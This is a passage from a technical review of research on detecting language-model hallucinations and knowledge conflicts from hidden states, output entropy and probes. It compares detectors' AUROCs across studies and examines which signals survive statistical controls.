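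The two displacements had nearly the same length, with a norm ratio between 0.97 and 1.02 at every depth reported for LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and StableLM-2 1.6B. But their directions differed. Halfway through the layers, the cosine between them was 0.69, 0.65 and 0.77 respectively. Marín concludes that a detector which compares norms will miss the difference between right and wrong. That seems correct for these displacements, although the ratio doesn't describe the norms of the whole hidden states.

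It is less clear how much of the turning has to do with truth. Marín included 52 neutral queries in which neither completion was factually better. In LLaMA-2, the similarity between the two whole states fell to 0.49 for the hard factual queries and to 0.59 for the neutral ones. Measured as the drop from 1, the divergence for neutral queries was about 80% of that for hard factual queries. Most of the divergence therefore appears to come from reading two different answers, whichever one is true.

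A number computed from probabilities also separated the two cases. Marín applied the logit lens at each layer and calculated the correct token's share of the two candidates' combined probability. After a right answer, this share rose to between 0.77 and 0.90. After a wrong one, it fell as low as 0.08 in the two larger models. Marín calls the fall "active suppression" of the truth. The two results are nearly symmetrical, which is what we'd expect if the state simply gives more probability to whichever token the model has just read. Marín mentions this possibility and compares it to confirmation bias.

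None of the effects appeared in Qwen2 1.5B, which Marín takes as a sign that they emerge with scale. The evidence for a size threshold is weak, because StableLM-2 shows the effects and is only slightly larger. The Qwen2 readings are also odd, since the probe gave a valid result at only one layer and the correct token's share was 0.50 after both right and wrong answers. Marín acknowledges that the architecture may be responsible, and a measurement fault also seems possible.

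### Claims that models adopted and claims they resisted

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) had already made the comparison that Zhang and Lin's filter excluded. They gave Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B questions along with a passage that contradicted the model's own answer, then sorted the cases by whether the model followed the passage or its memory. Neither the norm nor the L1 norm (the sum of the entries' absolute values) differed significantly between the two groups.

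In Llama 3 8B, a probe trained to distinguish passages that contradict the model's memory from passages that support it reached about 90% accuracy. Its accuracy was at chance in the earliest layers, improved from about the eighth layer and peaked around the fourteenth. A second probe, trained to predict whether the model would follow the passage or its memory, peaked two or three layers later. This suggests that the conflict becomes readable before the choice does. However, the contradicting passages also differ from the supporting ones as texts, so the first probe may have detected oddities in the altered passages rather than the conflict with the model's memory.

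Zhao and colleagues also found a difference in what they call skewness, meaning how unevenly a state's size is spread over its entries. One of their three measures is the Hoyer index:

Hoyer = (√d − ‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖) / (√d − 1)

The states (5, 0, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) both have a norm of 5, but the first has a Hoyer index of 1 and the second 0. In Llama 3 8B, states between layers 20 and 30 were significantly more skewed when the model answered from the passage than when it answered from memory.

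The index differs even though neither of the two norms used to compute it does. This is probably because both norms rise and fall together from one question to the next, and taking their ratio cancels that shared variation.

Skewness has features of both scalar and directional signals. It is a single number that needs no training and no chosen direction, but it varies with where the state points relative to the coordinate axes. It doesn't depend on the state's length, since doubling every entry leaves it unchanged. A monitor could therefore use skewness to detect some changes of direction without a probe. Here, skewness tracked which source the model used once there was a conflict, so it may not reveal whether there is one.

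### Which part of the change affects the answer

The measurements above are correlations, but Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) intervened on hidden states in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*. They used a version of Qwen3-8B that can receive a new fact through the prompt or through a small weight update, which a second network generates from a text. They measured how a false fact changed the hidden state and divided this change into a part parallel to the original state and a part perpendicular to it. Then they added each part separately to the original state.

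At the last prompt token, adding the perpendicular part greatly raised the probability of the false answer, while adding the parallel part had a much weaker effect at nearly all layers. We would expect this from the normalisation, because adding the parallel part only rescales the state. (Perpendicular here means perpendicular to the hidden state h, while Zhang and Lin's cosines involve the correct token's vector w.) *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar result for changes unrelated to conflict. Scrambling the direction of one component of the hidden state disrupted the output far more than shrinking that component.

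Knowing only that a signal is perpendicular to h doesn't help much in building a monitor, because that leaves every dimension except one. Zheng and colleagues found more specific directions by averaging the perpendicular parts over 1,000 examples, separately for facts from the prompt and facts from the weight update. They tested the two averages on 100 new examples in which the prompt, the update and the model's memory all disagreed. Adding either average shifted probability towards the answer from the same source.

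Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, built on Zhang and Lin's idea. They found the layer where the average hidden states with and without a conflicting passage differ most in angle, and used the difference between the averages as a steering direction. On one set of altered passages, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards its memory increased the share of answers based on memory from 34% to 57%. Steering it towards the passage increased the share based on the passage from 49% to 56%. The gains towards memory ranged from 8 percentage points in Qwen3-8B to 48 in Gemma 2 9B.

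As a control, which Zhang and Lin lack, Lou and colleagues also computed directions from passages that agreed with the model's answer or were irrelevant to it. These had weaker effects on the choice of source than the direction computed from conflicting passages, so that direction reflects more than the presence of extra text in the prompt. But they too derived it only from cases where the model had adopted the passage's answer. Their results show that the direction influences which source the model uses, but they didn't test whether reading it would reveal a conflict.

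### Conflicting documents and instructions

A conflict between two documents is easier to study in one respect, because both answers are in the prompt. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave two small models pairs of contradictory documents, such as one dating the first Pokémon game to 1996 and another dating it to 1989. They averaged the hidden states separately for answers from the first document and answers from the second, then subtracted the first average from the second to get a direction. Readings along this direction identified the document the model used with an AUROC of 0.99 in Qwen 0.8B and 0.98 in Gemma 3 1B, and the method still worked when the documents swapped places.

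Those readings come from the tokens of the answer itself, when the choice is already visible in the text. In Qwen, readings from before the answer were much weaker. To check that the direction does more than reflect the answer, Assefa and Cho steered along it. In Qwen, steering one way raised the share of answers from the second document from 52% to 75%, and steering the other way lowered it to 32%, while a random direction hardly changed it. In Gemma, steering changed only 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction.

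A user would want to know that the documents disagree, but Qwen's answers mentioned the disagreement in only 35% of 1,500 cases, even though the prompt included an instruction to do so. Assefa and Cho found a different direction that predicted whether an answer would mention the conflict, which they read in a later layer before the answer began. It was a weaker predictor, with an AUROC of 0.77 for any mention of the conflict and 0.86 for answers that declined to take a side. A monitor for silently resolved conflicts would need to combine this kind of reading with evidence that a conflict existed.

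*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) studied conflicting instructions in Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) sets a minimum of ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. Other conflicts were between people of different status, such as a CEO and an intern. Across 120,000 prompts, a probe on the last prompt token predicted which instruction, if either, the reply would follow, with an AUROC above 0.89. Unlike the document readings, this prediction can be made before the model writes anything.

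The probe directions for system–user conflicts had cosines between −0.02 and 0.03 with those for the other conflicts, about what random vectors of this width would give. The directions for the different social conflicts had cosines of 0.10 to 0.13 with each other, which is well above chance but still small. So the hidden state may have no general "conflict" direction that a monitor could read, at least for instructions.

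A contradiction in the prompt doesn't guarantee one inside the model. Zeng measured how much the attention to each instruction raised or lowered the logit of the first output token. The two effects had opposite signs in only 26% of system–user cases and 16% of cases that set a majority against a minority. The measurement covers a single token and one route through the network, so the true figures could be higher.

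*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a conflict in the input from one that is active at a particular step of the reasoning, here in models that reason about images. A language model labelled the stretches of text in which a conflict was active, and the researchers trained linear probes to detect them. Scoring each stretch by its highest probe reading gave AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99 in three models.

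A live monitor wouldn't know where those stretches begin and end. The probe did worse token by token, missing 47% of the conflict tokens and flagging 11% of the others. Tang and colleagues attribute the misses partly to words within a labelled stretch that carry little meaning of their own.

They also tried a measure based on activation size: the share of attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) whose output norm exceeds a threshold. When a conflict was active, this share fell in the two 7-billion-parameter models but rose in the 11-billion-parameter model. The norms Zhang and Lin measured also rose in some models and fell in others. Activation size may therefore carry some information about conflict, but someone would have to determine for each model whether a rise or a fall indicates it.

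### Entropy under conflict

*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) measured entropy directly. The researchers continued training GPT-2 XL on invented biographies. For 1,000 of the people, the training data contained two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as the person's university. They trained a twin model on only one biography per person. They then prompted both models for the disputed facts and used the logit lens to compute next-token entropy at each layer.

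Entropy fell similarly in both models until layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the twin but rose towards 1 in the model with conflicting knowledge. If the unit is bits, 1 is the entropy of an even split between two answers. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models. Entropy monitors are especially well suited to these conflicts because the training data gave both answers similar support. A forceful claim in the prompt may outweigh the model's memory, which would prevent an even split.

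In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had models infer a hidden arithmetic operation from worked examples, one of which followed a different operation from the rest. That example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across their tests, and by as much as 58. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the odd example's operation 81% of the time.

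Probes found evidence for both operations in the early and middle layers, so this fully counts as a representational conflict. The conflict also affected the output probabilities. When Jiao and colleagues asked for the operation itself, the odd example lowered the probability of the correct operation from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong operation from 0.00 to 0.22. The model may have given some individual answers with full confidence, which pooled figures like these would not show, but the figures don't fit the idea that conflicts generally leave the output looking confident.

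A detector can also use the change in confidence between two runs. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) defines "confidence gain" as how much more certain the model becomes about the next token when the context is added. It counts a large loss of certainty as a conflict, with a threshold chosen separately for each model. Like Zhang and Lin's cosine, this method needs a second run, but it doesn't need the correct answer. It can miss the Venus case, where the model may be equally sure in both runs.

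Scalar signals have a mixed record on the separate task of predicting which side will win a conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites 2024 results in which semantic entropy had almost no correlation (r = 0.003) with whether a model resisted the context. However, Zheng and colleagues measured the probability of the model's original answer before introducing any conflict, and it averaged 0.96 when the model later kept that answer and 0.84 when it followed the prompt.

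### A case where the norm did better

In *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026), the norm separated cases that directional measures did not. Korun tried to provoke three kinds of hallucination in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). Some prompts gave almost no context ("It is"), some were ambiguous (a "bat" that could be an animal or sports equipment), and some combined technical terms that the model had almost certainly never seen together. There were 15 prompts of each kind. The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

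The last layer's hidden states had an average norm of 237.3 for the unfamiliar combinations, 245.8 for the weak prompts and 243.6 for the ambiguous prompts. The average for the unfamiliar combinations was 3.5% lower than for the weak prompts, and it was the lowest of the three in 19 of the 20 runs. Two measures of direction, both based on the cosine between a state and the centres of clusters of typical states, showed no reliable differences.

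The norm result is weaker than the count of 19 out of 20 suggests. The difference from the weak prompts was statistically significant in four runs, and the difference from the ambiguous prompts in three. All 20 runs also used the same 45 prompts, so their agreement is weak evidence about other prompts. As Korun acknowledges, the unfamiliar prompts contain rare words, which might affect the norm on their own. The directional measures were also crude. They were not trained to separate the groups, and nearly all states scored above 0.98 on them, so a trained probe might have done better.

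Korun's analysis shows how other work on hidden states could overstate its findings. Tokens from the same continuation resemble each other, so 60 of them aren't 60 independent observations. When Korun treated them as independent, differences between groups came out as significant 4 to 16 times as often as under the proper test. The apparent directional effects were among those that disappeared under that test.

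The unfamiliar prompts also involve ignorance rather than conflict, because GPT-2 had no correct answer to suppress. The result therefore doesn't contradict Zhang and Lin's measurements, but it counts against the broader view that a model's failures can be detected in the direction of its hidden states and never in their length.

The numbers are strikingly similar. Korun's most distinctive signal is a gap of 3.5%, while Zhang and Lin describe changes of 1% and 6% as stable or slightly compressed norms, and Marín treats anything within 3% as constant. We can't tell from an average gap whether a norm monitor would work, because that depends on how much norms vary between prompts of the same kind. If norms are normally distributed, a gap of 3.5% gives an AUROC of 0.99 when their standard deviation is 1%, but only 0.60 when it is 10%.

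## Hallucination detectors compared

Researchers compare detectors by running them on the same answers and calculating each one's AUROC, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Most of these comparisons concern hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. The best kind of detector varies between comparisons, largely because the answers tested contain different kinds of error.

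In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy, a scalar signal, predicted wrong answers much better than three other methods. They tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, from trivia to biomedicine and arithmetic word problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. P(True), which shows the model its own answer and takes the probability that the model calls it true, reached 0.698, and ordinary entropy over whole answers reached 0.691. A linear probe on the final hidden state scored lowest, at 0.687, and did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

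The test also counted errors that a model repeats in every sample, which semantic entropy isn't meant to catch, so 0.790 understates how well it detects wrong answers that change with the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues also argued that a probe can in principle detect repeated errors, so if it loses to semantic entropy, seed-dependent answers must make up much of what these models get wrong. But the probe could also have lost because it was weak. It read the last layer, whereas *The Confidence Manifold* found that in models with a billion or more parameters, the best layer for such a probe is between 46% and 75% of the way through the network. Semantic entropy also had the advantage of using ten sampled answers per question.

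### Certain errors on known questions

Some repeated errors occur on questions that the model can answer. To find them, Simhi and colleagues first established which answers each model knew. They took questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and generated six answers to each, one by always choosing the most likely token and five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a model as knowing the answer only if all six matched the reference exactly, which happened for about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one third of the Natural Questions. They excluded the 3% to 5% of questions that got some right answers but fewer than six.

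They then asked the known questions again after a harmless preamble. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it said Arctic fox when the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Other preambles gave the user a hesitant personality or described two students cramming for a test. Models got between 4% and 14% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the preamble and the question set.

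Finally, Simhi and colleagues used three scores to decide which of these errors the model made with certainty: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each score, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. This tends to keep the number of certain errors low.

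As reported earlier, 9% to 43% of errors on known questions counted as certain. With the most natural preambles, models got about 4% to 11% of known questions wrong, so errors counted as certain would affect somewhere between 0.3% and 5% of the questions a model knows.

The threshold for calling an answer "certain" can also be low. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, it was a first-token probability of only 0.5 for the base version of Mistral 7B, and about 20% of that model's errors exceeded it. The version trained to follow instructions was more confident when wrong, with about 20% of its errors at 0.9 or higher. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one.

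High-certainty errors tend to recur when the preamble changes. On Natural Questions, the sets of these errors under two different preambles overlapped by 13% to 41% (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 4% to 14%. Any imperfect score will put some errors on the wrong side of a threshold, but if these cases were only noise of that kind, a new preamble should produce a new set of them. The overlap doesn't show that they have a cause of their own, because a model whose confidence is stable from one preamble to the next would produce the same overlap.

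Simhi and colleagues then measured what share of high-certainty errors different methods prevented. Prompts that ask the model to reflect on its answer, or otherwise try to improve its accuracy, did worst. Methods that decline to answer when sampled answers disagree or entropy is high did somewhat better, but they performed much worse than on errors in general, as expected when the errors were chosen for high certainty. A linear probe on layer 15 performed almost as well as on errors in general. When the researchers raised the proportion of high-certainty errors in its training data to 65%, the probe beat the existing methods by 1% to 5%.

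So a targeted probe solves only a small part of the problem. The researchers also provoked the errors with preambles they chose, and errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

### Output signals and probes on misconceptions

*The Confidence Manifold* found a much larger advantage for probes. Its teacher-forced test gave eleven models, ranging from 124 million to 14 billion parameters, the 817 TruthfulQA questions about misconceptions with prepared right and wrong answers. A logistic regression was then trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the hidden state at the last token. All the answers to a given question went into either the training data or the test data. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97.

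For four of the models, the paper also gives the scores of output signals:

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The advantage almost disappears on more ordinary questions. The directional monitor in this comparison measures whether a hidden state lies closer to the average state for right answers or for wrong ones. With Qwen2 7B, it scored 0.97 on SciQ (science exam questions), 0.96 on FEVER (claims to verify) and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, while P(True) scored 0.95, 0.93 and 0.93. On TruthfulQA, the monitor scored 0.93 and P(True) 0.48. P(True) scored 0.64 for the same model in the table, so it seems to depend a good deal on the set-up, but both scores are far below the monitor's.

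The paper's explanation is that TruthfulQA selects for questions that models answer confidently but wrongly. If a model favours a misconception, any signal taken from its output reflects that, including its answer when asked whether the misconception is true. On science questions, the model mostly favours the right answer, so asking it whether an answer is true works well.

A probe's training labels matter as much as its access to hidden states. On TruthfulQA, probes trained on correctness could separate right from wrong answers, but probes trained to predict semantic entropy couldn't. A usable monitor doesn't need very many labels. With Qwen2 7B, comparing distances to the two averages gave 0.78 from 25 labelled examples and 0.91 from 400.

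The comparison has two weaknesses. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn quirks in how a benchmark's wrong answers are written, which an untrained output signal can't exploit. The teacher-forced design also requires judging answers somebody else wrote, whereas semantic entropy measures how much a model's own answers vary. The researchers leave open whether the results hold for answers that models write freely.

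### Guesses and learned associations

The kind of error matters even among answers that models write themselves. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then ran each sentence again while blocking later tokens from attending to the subject's name, and measured how much the output probabilities changed.

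They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* if it was smaller. In an associated error, a model might say that Obama was born in Chicago because its training data often mention the two together. In an unassociated error, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might guess that she was born in Portland.

The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers:

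| Detector | Associated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Llama | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

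Every detector does well on guesses. The last row is a count of Wikipedia page views, which requires no access to the model, yet it beats one of the probes for Mistral. Presumably all five detectors are largely detecting that the subject is obscure.

The hidden states may explain why associated errors are harder to detect. In Llama, the states for the subject's name had about the same norm before an associated error as before a correct answer, and the output entropy was low in both cases. Before a guess, the norm was about 5% smaller in the middle layers and the entropy was much higher. Korun's unfamiliar prompts also lowered the norm, by 3.5%. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and that the same process produces both correct answers and associated errors. The two look alike partly because the study defined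 associated errors by a strong dependence on the subject, but the norms and entropies are separate evidence.

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors in the whole dataset. For the most popular subjects, the model got 52% of the facts right, made associated errors on 14% and guessed wrongly on 34%, so associated errors made up 29% of its mistakes. For the least popular subjects, they made up about 1%. A detector tested mostly on obscure facts will therefore score higher than it would on the famous people and places that users are more likely to ask about.

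Probes reached 0.94 on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA but at most 0.69 on associated errors, and this gap is harder to explain. Both kinds of error are confident, and output signals perform close to chance on both. One difference is that the TruthfulQA probes read the hidden state after a complete answer, while the last-token probe for associated errors read it before the model had written one. Another is that Cheang and colleagues didn't test whether the models knew the right answers, so some associated errors may be false beliefs. Tan and colleagues' probe scored between the two, at 0.79, on one model's self-consistent errors. Probes seem to have a real advantage over output signals on confident errors, but its size varies too much between set-ups to predict how well a new monitor would do.

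### A corrupted context and a wrong answer

The detectors above had to identify wrong answers. Goel and colleagues separated the task of detecting an error in the context from that of predicting that the error will make the final answer wrong, since the two are easy to confuse.

Their dataset contains 1,400 worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. In 500 of the solutions, every step is correct. The other 900 contain a planted error in one step, and later steps carry the wrong number forward. The errors are of five types: adding one to the result, using the wrong operator, using the wrong unit, multiplying by ten, and confusing a percentage with its remainder. The model receives the earlier steps as if it had written them.

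The probes detected planted errors with AUROCs above 0.98, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for each model variant's best output signal. The four variants without extended reasoning never hedged, so their wording gave no sign of the errors. When asked for a confidence score, they gave almost only extreme values, which did not indicate whether the answer was wrong.

Peak entropy scored exactly 0.500 in both Llama models, on both tasks. A detector that gives every case the same value would get this score, so the signal may not have been computed properly. The probe's result may partly reflect which numbers and words appear in the text. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe scored about 0.91 from these alone, using the average of the token vectors before the first layer, where the model hasn't yet combined any information across tokens. However, probes trained on four error types still detected the fifth with an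 AUROC above 0.91, even when the fifth was a result that was off by one, so they are unlikely to have only memorised the signs of particular errors.

The second task used only the problems with planted errors. A case counted as a failure if the model got the final answer right with the clean context but wrong with the planted error. The same probes did no better than guessing on this task.

This happens because every case in the second task contains a planted error, so a probe that detects planted errors gives them all high scores. There is no particular reason to expect the small differences between those scores to track what the model does next. Goel and colleagues trained the probe only on whether an error was present, not on its consequences, so the result doesn't rule out signs of an upcoming failure in the hidden states.

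There were also few failures to predict, because corruption can only spoil an answer that would otherwise be right, and without extended reasoning the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems. Qwen3-4B solved 29.1% of the clean problems and 27.9% of the corrupted ones. Those percentages fit a sample of 86 problems, which would leave at most 25 failures. A weak relationship could go unnoticed in a sample that small, although it is less likely to be missed in all five variants.

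One method of acting on the probe's alarms regenerated the suspect step and put the new version into the context. The share of corrupted cases that set off the probe fell from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, so most of the corruption seemed to be gone, but accuracy didn't improve in proportion. In Qwen2.5-3B, the method corrected 21 answers out of 65 and made 16 correct answers wrong. Another method sampled several continuations and kept the one with the lowest probe score. It corrected four answers and made one correct answer wrong, which is too few cases to say much about its value.

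A monitor for conflicts and a monitor for harm therefore need different tests. If one planted error in ten leads to a wrong answer, a perfect detector of planted errors would raise nine alarms over harmless errors for every alarm over a harmful one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a recalculation, but an alarm would be a poor reason to block an answer. The detector would also miss every wrong answer with another cause.

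Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, found the same split in diffusion language models, which fill in a hidden sequence over several rounds and don't have to write from left to right. They added typing errors to maths problems given to one such model, LLaDA 8B. A probe distinguished the garbled problems from the clean ones with an AUROC of about 0.996. The errors reduced accuracy from 56% to 37%, but average confidence only from 0.988 to 0.982. On the garbled problems, confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.575, and the garbling probe was close to chance at the same task.

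They say this is because the garbling score depends only on the question, not on the model's answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the test compares answers to different questions, and a measure of question difficulty could help with that. A more likely reason is that every problem in the test was garbled, just as every case in the second arithmetic task was corrupted.

Yadav and colleagues then trained a probe on whether the answers were correct, which the arithmetic study had not done. Using 200 labelled examples and the hidden states of the answer tokens, the probe reached 0.665, while ten signals from the same run that are easier to compute, including token entropy and answer length, stayed below 0.590. So the hidden states contained some information about correctness that the confidence score lacked. However, the gain disappeared for one of four random draws of typing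 errors.

Sampling was still better. Checking for agreement with one extra answer scored 0.711, and using ten extra answers scored 0.842. The probe was useful mainly when computation was limited. Averaging its score with one extra answer gave 0.754, but with three or more extra answers, sampling did better without the probe. As in the 2024 comparison, a scalar signal that can use several answers beat a probe applied to only one.

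### Scores that need no labels

All the probes above need labelled examples. Other detectors need no training and summarise the hidden states or attention weights in a single number. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) examines three of them.

Two start from the hidden states of all m tokens in a text. The dot products between every pair of states form an m × m table called the Gram matrix, and its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_m describe how far the states spread out in independent directions. The scores are

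hidden score = (1/m) Σ log λᵢ

matrix entropy = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ

If two tokens have states of length one at right angles to each other, both eigenvalues are 1, the hidden score is 0 and the matrix entropy is 0.69. If the two unit-length states are nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, the hidden score drops to −1.96 and the matrix entropy drops to 0.03. The third measure, the attention score, is the average logarithm of each token's attention to itself.

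Yeats and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B read prepared answers to questions about multiplication, dates in history and counting words. The correct answers followed a template that repeats the question, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then altered the answers in five ways. These are the AUROCs for the most severe version of each alteration, with the three subjects combined and the best layer chosen for each score:

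| Alteration | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedged wording ("probably") | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Answer repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

No score responds strongly to plain falsehood, and the scores point to opposite conclusions on repeated answers. Judging from the formulas, length and repetition seem to be responsible. Repeating an answer adds many tokens that are nearly copies of earlier ones, creating tiny eigenvalues that lower the hidden score. Matrix entropy isn't divided by the number of tokens, so it can keep rising as long as each copy adds something slightly new. If the token states were all at right angles to each other, it would be 2.3 with 10 tokens and 3.4 with 30. Cutting an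 answer short has the reverse effect on both scores. Each token in a longer text also has more tokens to attend to, which would lower the attention score.

Repetition may also explain the third row. A normal answer in this template copies the question, so its hidden states resemble those of the prompt. An answer to a different question contains fewer near-copies, and its hidden score is higher. A monitor built on these scores could therefore help spot rambling, truncated or off-topic text, but it would not be a general detector of false statements.

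Results on TruthfulQA support the same conclusion. *The Confidence Manifold* tested a version of the hidden score at eight layers of GPT-2 Large, and it scored between 0.51 and 0.53, compared with 0.79 for the distance to the two labelled averages. The norm of the hidden state scored between 0.51 and 0.62 in three models. Contrast-consistent search looks for a truth direction in pairs of contrasting statements without labels showing which one is true. It scored 0.85 in Mistral 7B and 0.80 in Qwen2 7B, but only 0.54 in GPT-2. A method can therefore find a useful direction without labels, at least in some models.

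The low scores for wrong numbers also arise because the hidden score differs more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so no single threshold suits all three subjects. Within multiplication alone, it detected the most severe errors with an AUROC of 0.92, but this fell to 0.57 when Yeats and colleagues combined the subjects. To correct for this, they compare each answer with altered copies. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number, compute the score for each copy, subtract the copies' average from the original's score and divide by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. On the smallest errors, this raised the combined AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. The method requires locating the answer in the text, running the model six more times and substituting plausible alternatives, which are easy to find for a number but much harder to find for a sentence.

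## What remains of the probe signal after controls

A probe can score well without detecting anything that a simpler monitor would miss. Wrong answers tend to come with low confidence, so the probe may have learned to detect the model's confidence from its hidden states. It may also have learned which questions are hard. Cheang and colleagues found that, for guesses about obscure people, a count of Wikipedia page views performed nearly as well as their probes. When someone else has prepared the answers, the probe may be detecting differences in wording between the right and wrong ones. Researchers can test each of these explanations by controlling for the simpler signal and measuring what the probe still adds.

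### Subtracting confidence

The usual tool is partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together apart from what a third one explains. Let x be the probe's score, y the model's error and z its uncertainty. Then

r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose probe scores and errors have a correlation of 0.5. If both also have a correlation of 0.7 with uncertainty, the partial correlation is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02, so uncertainty accounts for almost all of the probe's correlation with errors. If both have a correlation of only 0.5 with uncertainty, the partial correlation is 0.33. With several controls, one predicts the probe scores and the errors separately from the controls, then correlates the two sets of residuals.

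Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied this to next-token prediction. Carmichael ran the models on Wikipedia articles and recorded the loss for each token, which is −log p of the token that actually came next. A regression then predicted the loss from the top-token probability and the norm of the hidden state. The probe used a middle layer to predict whether the actual loss was above or below the regression's prediction. Carmichael then measured the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the loss, so that extreme values wouldn't dominate.

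| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Top-token probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Both | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Both, plus entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

The two standard controls, top-token probability and hidden-state norm, remove an average of 60.3% of the correlation across 14 models from six families, ranging from 44% in GPT-2 to 75.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. So more than half of the probe signal was usually available from the output. Nearly all of the reduction comes from top-token probability. The norm makes little difference, which agrees with the earlier finding that probes lose hardly any accuracy when researchers rescale hidden states to length one.

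Controlling for entropy removes a good deal more of the correlation, and the 60.3% figure doesn't include this control. In Qwen 2.5 7B, all three controls together leave a correlation of 0.103, only 16% of the original. Carmichael counts this model among those that keep their signal, but 0.103 is below the paper's detection limit of 0.15. That limit applies to the measure with two controls, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, a monitor can compute entropy as easily as top-token probability, so a probe should have to outperform both.

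Some signal survives in GPT-2. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.014, so 0.211 isn't an artefact of fitting many weights. Poorly calibrated confidence doesn't explain it either, because 0.319 remained when the standard controls were replaced with a small neural network that could combine confidence and norm freely. Carmichael also trained a network to predict the loss from the final layer's hidden state. Adding its predictions to the standard controls cut GPT-2's figure from 0.288 to 0.140. About half of what confidence misses can therefore still be read from the last layer. The rest seems to be readable only in earlier layers, at least by networks of the kind Carmichael tried.

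The paper also compares the probe with four statistics that need no training. In layer 11 of GPT-2, the probe's learned direction had a partial correlation of +0.282. The partial correlations for the other statistics were −0.002 for the norm, −0.010 for the sum of squared entries, −0.057 for the share of active entries and −0.110 for activation entropy, which measures how evenly activity is spread. Carmichael concludes that hand-made statistics lose their signal once confidence is controlled for.

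Two of these four results were almost certain in advance. The norm is one of the controls, so subtracting the controls leaves nothing of it to correlate with the loss. The sum of squares is the norm squared, so it ranks tokens in the same order. Activation entropy carries a little signal with the sign reversed, about as much as the trained probe finds in the weakest models. The table above is better evidence about the norm because it shows that the probe's signal doesn't depend on the norm.

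### Token loss and correct answers

Loss measures how surprising the text was to the model, not whether the model was wrong. If an article continues "The planet closest to the Sun is" with "also the smallest", a model that expected "Mercury" has a high loss but has made no factual error. If an article repeats a misconception that the model shares, the model has a low loss even though it is wrong. Carmichael states this restriction and makes no claim about truth or reasoning.

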